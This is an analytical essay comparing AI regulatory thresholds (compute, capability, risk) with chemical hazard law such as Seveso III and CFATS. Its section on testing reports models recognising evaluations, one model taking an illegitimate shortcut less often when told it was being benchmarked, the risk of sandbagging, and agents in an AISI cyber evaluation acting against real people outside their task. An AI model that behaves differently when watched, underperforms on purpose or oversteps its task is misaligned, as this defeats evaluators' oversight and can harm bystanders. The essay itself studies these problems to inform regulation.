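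Part of k may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If improvements help large runs most, a small developer gains less from them, and k would fall if developers stopped building larger models. The study estimates progress of only 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, but this is a long extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18.

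The price of running a finished AI model falls faster still, and this decline is easy to mistake for k. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the price of reaching a given benchmark score. The price falls when chips improve or sellers charge less. It also falls when a developer uses extra training compute to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so training compute can rise even as the price drops.

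Legislators could try to correct for the drift by counting "effective compute", training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a starting date. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. With Ho's range for k, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years after the starting date would count as between 4 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^28, a range too wide to decide who must obey a law.

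*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds to catch the same dangerous models, and that developers could eventually train such models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips. One A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 10^22 operations a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, one chip could train it in a year once that requirement had fallen by a factor of 10,000. At a constant rate of progress, this would take a little over eight years if the requirement falls threefold each year (k = 3), or four years if it falls tenfold (k = 10).

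### Distillation and the dispute over what to count

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, a developer could distill a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP into a student using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU and the American thresholds.

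The European Commission requires developers to count the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data for a student model, including data they later discard, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would also count the teacher model's compute, along with discarded versions of the model and any other computing the project needed. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of the model it had distilled. They would exempt models and data that the developer got free from others, and work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a company is not penalised for running more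 safety tests.

The choice of method can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer distils a model from an unreleased teacher of its own, using these amounts of compute:

| Activity | FLOP | Pre-training only | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | 1.5 × 10^24 | – | Counts | Counts |
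| Fine-tuning | 1.5 × 10^24 | – | Counts | Counts |
| Exploratory runs, later discarded | 4 × 10^24 | – | – | Counts |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10^25 | – | – | Counts |
| **Total** | | **8 × 10^24** | **1.1 × 10^25** | **4.5 × 10^25** |

The first method, which Heim and Koessler recommend, leaves the model below 10^25, and the other two put it above.

Counting the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total closes a loophole, but it can also exaggerate the hazard, because a weak student is not dangerous just because its teacher took a lot of compute to train. Leaving the teacher's compute out makes thresholds go out of date faster. Researchers who estimate k usually leave it out too, so part of the progress they measure comes from distillation. Their higher estimates of k are the relevant ones for a law that also leaves it out. Distillation is limited, though, because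 it mostly brings existing abilities to smaller models and doesn't by itself advance the frontier.

### Adding amounts together

Five tonnes of chlorine in one tank and five in another can release ten tonnes of gas, so it makes sense for Seveso III to add them. Two models trained separately with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each are not equivalent to one model trained with 10^25. A company could train five models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, 4.5 times the EU threshold in total, without any of them passing it. Their combined compute would be a poor measure of what any one of them could do, though some models may be more dangerous in combination.

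Compute adds up when it goes into the same model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that merges two models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, has to count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the merged model. Later fine-tuning by the same developer also adds to the total, so a model can pass the threshold after release, much as an operator can exceed a chemical quantity limit by topping up a tank.

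A different rule applies when another company does the fine-tuning. That company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this as an indicative test of whether the modification has significantly changed the model. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

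This limits the burden on the many businesses that adapt someone else's model. But a company that modifies a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can use 3 × 10^25 FLOP without reaching the one-third mark, even though a new model trained with that amount would be presumed to have systemic risk. Under Seveso III, by contrast, a given tonnage counts the same however full the rest of the site is.

Casper and colleagues note that modest further training can substantially alter a highly capable model. The one-third guideline is much more lenient than Seveso III's 2% rule, and it depends on the size of the modification rather than its possible effects.

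### The lower threshold for biological models

The American executive order of October 2023 set two compute thresholds for models. Companies had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected these models against theft, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

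The lower figure resembles Seveso III's separate quantities for different substances. It was a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Under Seveso III, the lower-tier quantity for chlorine is 1/250 of the quantity for petrol, and the quantity for phosgene is about 1/8,000 of it. But Seveso III's Annex I has dozens of separate entries, while the order had only one exception to its general threshold.

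That exception also covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model on data that was 40% biological. This is 50 times the biological threshold, but the order would have left the model out because it fell under the general threshold and reached only a twentieth of it. Seveso III, by contrast, counts a substance that is both toxic and flammable toward both sums.

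None of the frontier laws now in force or due to take effect in January has a replacement. The European Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP, but to indicate that a model is general-purpose, and only if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only design proteins would probably fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute its training took. Heim and Koessler expect other regulation to deal with some dangerous models of this sort.

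### Copies and ways out

Anyone who has a model's file can copy it without using any more training compute. Measured by training compute, one copy in a laboratory therefore counts the same as a million copies working at once, though the million could do far more damage. Unlike chlorine, a model can also leave a site as a copy while the original stays, so a law cannot draw a boundary around it as Seveso III does around an establishment. EU law instead covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

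According to Heim and Koessler, the 2023 order also required companies to report computing clusters above a certain capacity, whatever they used them for. Cluster capacity is closer than training compute to a quantity of a substance on a site. A cluster's owner can reduce it by removing chips, as a waterworks can reduce its stock of chlorine, but a developer cannot reduce the compute it has already used to train a model.

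If a developer argues that its model should be an exception despite being above the EU threshold, the European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because the model still poses the risks that the safeguards are meant to control. Chemical regulators likewise count the chlorine in a tank, however strong the tank is. The EU is treating the model as a hazard here, even though the training compute that brings it under the rules is only a proxy.

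A developer can also avoid a threshold by waiting. At k = 3, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^26 in a year, and at k = 10 the same drop will take less than six months. The model will be just as capable. Heim and Koessler regard such gains as gradual technical progress, not as evasion, but the threshold still no longer covers a model that it would once have covered.

### How many models will pass

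Larger budgets and cheaper chips are pushing more models above the thresholds, while better methods are giving models below them dangerous abilities. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold. It projects the world's total AI compute and divides it among models of different sizes as in past years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute used in the largest training run and the number of models that will come close to it.

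| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central figure | Range |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario. Both forecasts use a database of notable models, so they probably miss many smaller ones.

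In April 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning's central forecast implies that the first group will grow more than fivefold in under four years. The number of Seveso establishments in the same 27 countries grew by 2% between 2018 and 2022.

Epoch AI's first forecast falls due in a few weeks, but a reliable count for late 2026 is hard to find. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 stops in mid-2025, and only two of its entries, Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. GPT-6 Astra has since passed that mark, but Anthropic has reportedly said that most of its 2026 models did not. If most models from other leading developers also stayed below 10^26, the total could be closer to the conservative ten than to 30.

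### Up or down, and who decides

Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Regulators may need to lower it because better methods reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities each year. They may have reason to raise it if they learn that models just above it are fairly harmless, if society gets better at withstanding attacks, or as more small developers can afford to train models above it.

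Whether the threshold should fall or rise over time depends on what the law is for. A law meant to catch every model that could help make a biological weapon needs a threshold that falls as methods improve. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to models that match the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects that standard to rise over time. A threshold based on that definition should rise too, and legislators could tie it to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest, with the number fairly stable through 2028. Such a rule would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it would stop covering older models that were no less dangerous than before. Chemical regulators do not face this choice, because they have no reason to stop covering ten tonnes of chlorine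 when another site builds a tank for a thousand.

European governments have mostly discussed raising the figure. In July 2025, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favoured a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and could add benchmarks at the same time, whereas California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months.

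## Are capability thresholds closer to hazard-based rules?

Capability thresholds are closer to chemical hazard rules than compute thresholds are, because they depend on what a model can do rather than on how much compute was used to train it. But Seveso III's ten-tonne threshold for chlorine accounts for both how dangerous chlorine is and how much of it a site holds, while a capability threshold usually accounts only for the danger. Capability is also much harder to measure than the quantity of a chemical in a tank.

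### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between compute, capability and risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, it might state that a model must not increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

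Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Engineers can estimate such figures partly because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records of attacks planned with AI.

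Koessler and colleagues therefore consider risk thresholds ideal in theory but too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a model may go ahead. They would use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on capability for the decision. They would use training compute only to identify models that need a closer look.

Suppose a government will accept an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year that a model leads to a biological attack with mass casualties. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly:

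R = N × a × Δ

Here N is the number of groups that try to build such a weapon each year, a is the share of them that can use the model, and Δ is how much the model raises each group's chance of success. If 20 groups try and all of them can use the model, Δ can be at most 0.0001/20, or 5 in a million. If the developer's customer checks keep out nine groups in ten, Δ can be ten times as large.

The same ability can be acceptable in one model and unacceptable in another, depending on who can use each model. A threshold that mentions only the ability therefore relies on an unstated assumption about users. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely such harm was.

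### Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU Code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a capability threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's is in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026. The table compares that policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Providers can sign the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

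| Document | Threshold | Who decides that a model has reached it | What is then due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic | Filters on requests and answers, checks on users exempt from the filters, rewards for finding ways around them, security against theft |
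| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for groups with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Google | A safety case that the company reviews before general release, and stronger security |
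| EU Code | Tiers that the provider defines, mainly by capability, for each systemic risk | The provider, which reports to the European Commission | More safeguards, or no release, if the risk is unacceptable by the provider's own criteria |

The company thresholds are similar but not equivalent. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, which makes it partly a risk threshold, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The EU Code lists the risks that providers must assess and requires measurable tiers, but each provider sets the levels. Under Seveso III, by contrast, legislators set the threshold quantity for chlorine, and it is the same at every plant.

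California's SB 53 gives companies' capability thresholds some legal force, because it requires large frontier developers to include them in the frameworks they must follow. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, with the largest changes in February. Until then, the company had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke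 promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

In 1970, Congress responded to a similar worry about competition by passing a law that applied to everyone. Anthropic cannot impose such a law on its competitors, but it concludes in its policy that third parties should probably decide which frontier developers must make a case that their models are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

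### Anthropic's November 2026 determination

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it met if AI makes two years of normal progress in one year, or is expected to, for reasons that plausibly include automation. If the computing power and efficiency of training together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year.

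On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model and the disclosure concerns the direction of the company's research. In this respect the threshold is more like Ball and Ramakrishnan's company trigger than a list of hazardous substances.

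The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unpublished data that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

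A Seveso operator equally close to the lower threshold for chlorine has 9.85 tonnes and can weigh it. Anthropic and METR had to estimate what the rate of progress would have been without AI, and then how much of the difference AI had caused. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished, which is a good reason to let a company act on its forecasts rather than wait for firmer evidence. But relying on forecasts also makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic's redactions kept some of its forecasts out of METR's public assessment.

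At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security. It also plans to keep detailed records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of threats from employees or other AI systems. It plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and to write progress reports with outside review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can request such reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But the policy doesn't require a regulator's approval, whereas the authorities examine a Seveso safety report before a new upper-tier site can open.

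### What would count as the quantity?

A model's capability corresponds to a substance's hazard category in Seveso III. Tonnage could correspond to the number of running copies of the model, the number of people who can use it, or the computing power available to run it.

Copies of a model matter most for work that many of them can do at once, such as breaking into computer networks. Computing power limits how many can run. A typical language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 10^13 operations a second. At 30% of their rated speed, the 25,000 chips that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4 would supply about 2.3 × 10^18 operations a second, enough for roughly 230,000 copies, though memory and other limits could reduce that number. Inspectors can count the chips and owners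 can remove them, as with tonnes of a chemical.

For help with biological weapons, the number of copies matters much less, because one good answer could be enough to help someone build a weapon. The number of users is a better measure. Suppose one person in ten million would use a model to try to build a weapon. A group of 1,000 researchers would include 0.0001 such people on average, even without any vetting, while 500 million members of the public would include 50.

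The number of copies of a model that should trigger safety duties depends on the capability, just as Seveso III sets different quantities for petrol and dioxin. A capability threshold without a quantity in effect applies from the first copy. This makes sense for the most dangerous capabilities, but is too broad for those that do serious damage only at large scale.

Some existing rules take loose account of quantity. The European Commission can consider the number of business users when it designates a model below the compute threshold. The EU Code lists users, computing power and the ease of running many copies among the factors a provider should consider, but gives no amounts. Anthropic calls its thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds, and one applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, which is a kind of quantity but has no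 unit. The three American state laws have no criteria based on the number of copies or users.

A rule that counted copies of a model would have to treat publishing the model for anyone to download as an unlimited quantity, since nobody could count the copies. It would also have to account for use inside AI companies, where a few hundred copies training the next model could do more harm than millions in public use.

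### How much a test result depends on the tester

Chemical hazard classes depend on standard tests. To find a liquid's flashpoint, a technician warms a sample in a standard cup, applies a flame at intervals and notes the temperature at which the vapour ignites. Any competent laboratory gets nearly the same answer. Animal toxicity tests vary more, but they still follow a published method, and a manufacturer can't make a chemical less toxic by putting less effort into the test.

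An AI evaluation shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. They can get more out of it by letting it reason step by step, giving it software tools, or letting it try many times and keeping the best result. If a model finds a working attack in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a tester who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of seeing it succeed at least once. The two could easily put the same model on different sides of a threshold. A failed test is therefore much weaker evidence about what a model can do than a successful one.

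In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques such as repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning, although it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

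Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved as its developer intended. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The 96% figure measures how often the model suspected a test, not whether its behaviour changed. It would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate in ordinary use. If the model suspected a test in only 5% of real tasks, it could tell the two apart, but not if it suspected one almost everywhere.

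Some more direct evidence that behaviour changes comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison covers a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

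Anthropic has studied the question with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judging model linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

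All these results concern conduct, such as cheating, more than ability. The corresponding danger for a capability threshold is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. None of the results shows Fable or Mythos doing this, but they give testers another reason to distrust a low score. Chemists have no equivalent problem, because chlorine's toxicity doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

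Chemists can also test a few grams of a dangerous substance, whereas AI testers have to run the whole model. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

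### The reward for not looking

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. If a company's duties begin when it discovers one, it can delay them by testing less. Chemical law has the same weakness where duties depend on what a firm knows about its reactions, but not where they depend on tonnes, since the ten-person supplier holds thirty tonnes of chlorine whether or not it measures them.

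Legislators can deal with part of the problem by making the tests compulsory above a threshold that a developer can't avoid through ignorance, as the AI Act does for models above its compute threshold. The developer may still put little effort into them.

Outside testers have less reason to go easy on a model, if they can get access to it. AISI's access has depended on developers' consent. Kelly (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, for Mythos 5.1. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release, but an operator that owes a Seveso safety report can't choose to skip the authority's examination for a year. The EU Code generally requires independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a provider can't find qualified ones. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

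Another remedy is to presume that a model has crossed the threshold until its developer shows otherwise. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold. Such a rule removes the incentive to avoid testing, because a developer that doesn't test its model has to pay for precautions it may not need. But small developers with harmless models would also have to pay for either the precautions or an expensive evaluation. The rule is therefore practical only if a cheaper screening method first narrows down the models to which it applies.

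### Screening first, testing second

In a two-stage design, an easily checked measure determines which cases the regulator examines, and the examination determines which duties apply. The EPA's program levels for chemical processes work this way.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A full evaluation costs $1 million and detects 90% of dangerous models. Evaluating every model would cost $1 billion and find 18 of the 20. If a compute threshold first selects 50 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones, the evaluations cost $50 million and find about 16.

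The screen saves 95% of the cost but misses about two additional dangerous models. No evaluation, however good, can find a model that the screen has excluded. It therefore makes sense to set the screen's threshold low, since a harmless model caught by mistake needs only an evaluation, not the full set of precautions.

The EU's rules roughly follow this pattern, with a compute test first and an evaluation afterwards. California uses revenue as its second test, so a small company with a dangerous model can avoid the heavier duties without anyone having to examine what the model can do.

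Many experts accept that different thresholds should serve different purposes. This finding comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it to give their views in September and October 2024. Of these 379 people, 166 (44%) took part, rating 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. All questions were optional, and each statement drew between 112 and 161 answers.

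Participants generally agreed on these points:

- There should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and not all of them should depend on the model.
- Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and governments should be able to enforce them.
- Neither AI companies nor governments should set them alone.
- A company that exceeds a threshold should disclose this publicly and inform the main parties concerned.
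- Compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

They disagreed about what role compute should otherwise play. Some valued it because outsiders can check it easily, while others thought that developers could game it and that it would soon be out of date. They also did not agree on how many threshold levels there should be, or on what a company should do after exceeding one, apart from reporting it.

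The agreement on who should set thresholds is a problem for the company frameworks, in which each developer sets its own. But Schuett and colleagues warn that respondents were never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and that the questions may have implied they were. The answers also predate California's law and the EU Code.

Two-stage regulation has precedents outside AI. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues searched the whole US federal government for relevant agencies in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024). They ranked the EPA highest on a combination of five measures, including its use of risk assessments and its fines on powerful companies. They present the ranking as a list of candidates for study, not an endorsement. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the US Department of Homeland Security began to apply in 2007, are an especially close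 precedent for a design that combines a screen that is easy to apply with a separate examination.

CFATS was meant to stop terrorists from attacking chemical sites or stealing from them. It worked in four steps:

1. The department published a list of more than 300 chemicals, each with a screening quantity. Chlorine had two, 2,500 pounds where the worry was a release and 500 pounds where it was theft, because a thief can carry a small amount to a crowded place.
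2. A facility with a screening quantity had 60 days to fill in an online questionnaire, called a Top-Screen, about its chemicals and location.
3. The department used the answers to decide whether the facility was high-risk. If so, it assigned the facility to one of four tiers, with Tier 1 for the highest risk.
4. A high-risk facility assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards, which were more demanding in the higher tiers.

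The ten-person supplier's thirty tonnes of chlorine are about 26 times the screening quantity for a release, so it would have had to complete the Top-Screen questionnaire. Congress excluded some kinds of site, including public waterworks, but not small firms. A facility didn't need a security plan just because it crossed the screening quantity. More than 40,000 facilities filed a Top-Screen over the life of the programme, but only about 3,200 were in a risk tier near its end.

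The programme had weaknesses at both stages. The screen relied on facilities to report themselves, and the West Fertilizer Company never filed a Top-Screen, although it held far more ammonium nitrate than the screening quantity. After the company's facility exploded, the department compared its own records with the EPA's to look for other missing sites. An AI regulator could similarly compare developers' notifications with the records of firms that rent out chips.

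The examination was imperfect too. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that the department's method for assigning tiers left out economic damage and differences in how vulnerable the sites were. An examination can therefore turn out to be just another, more expensive proxy.

Congress had always authorized CFATS temporarily, and it let the authorization expire on 28 July 2023. The department could no longer require Top-Screens, inspect sites or enforce security plans. The supplier's chlorine would have been just as attractive to a thief after that date, but a new firm that bought the same amount would not have had to report it to the department.
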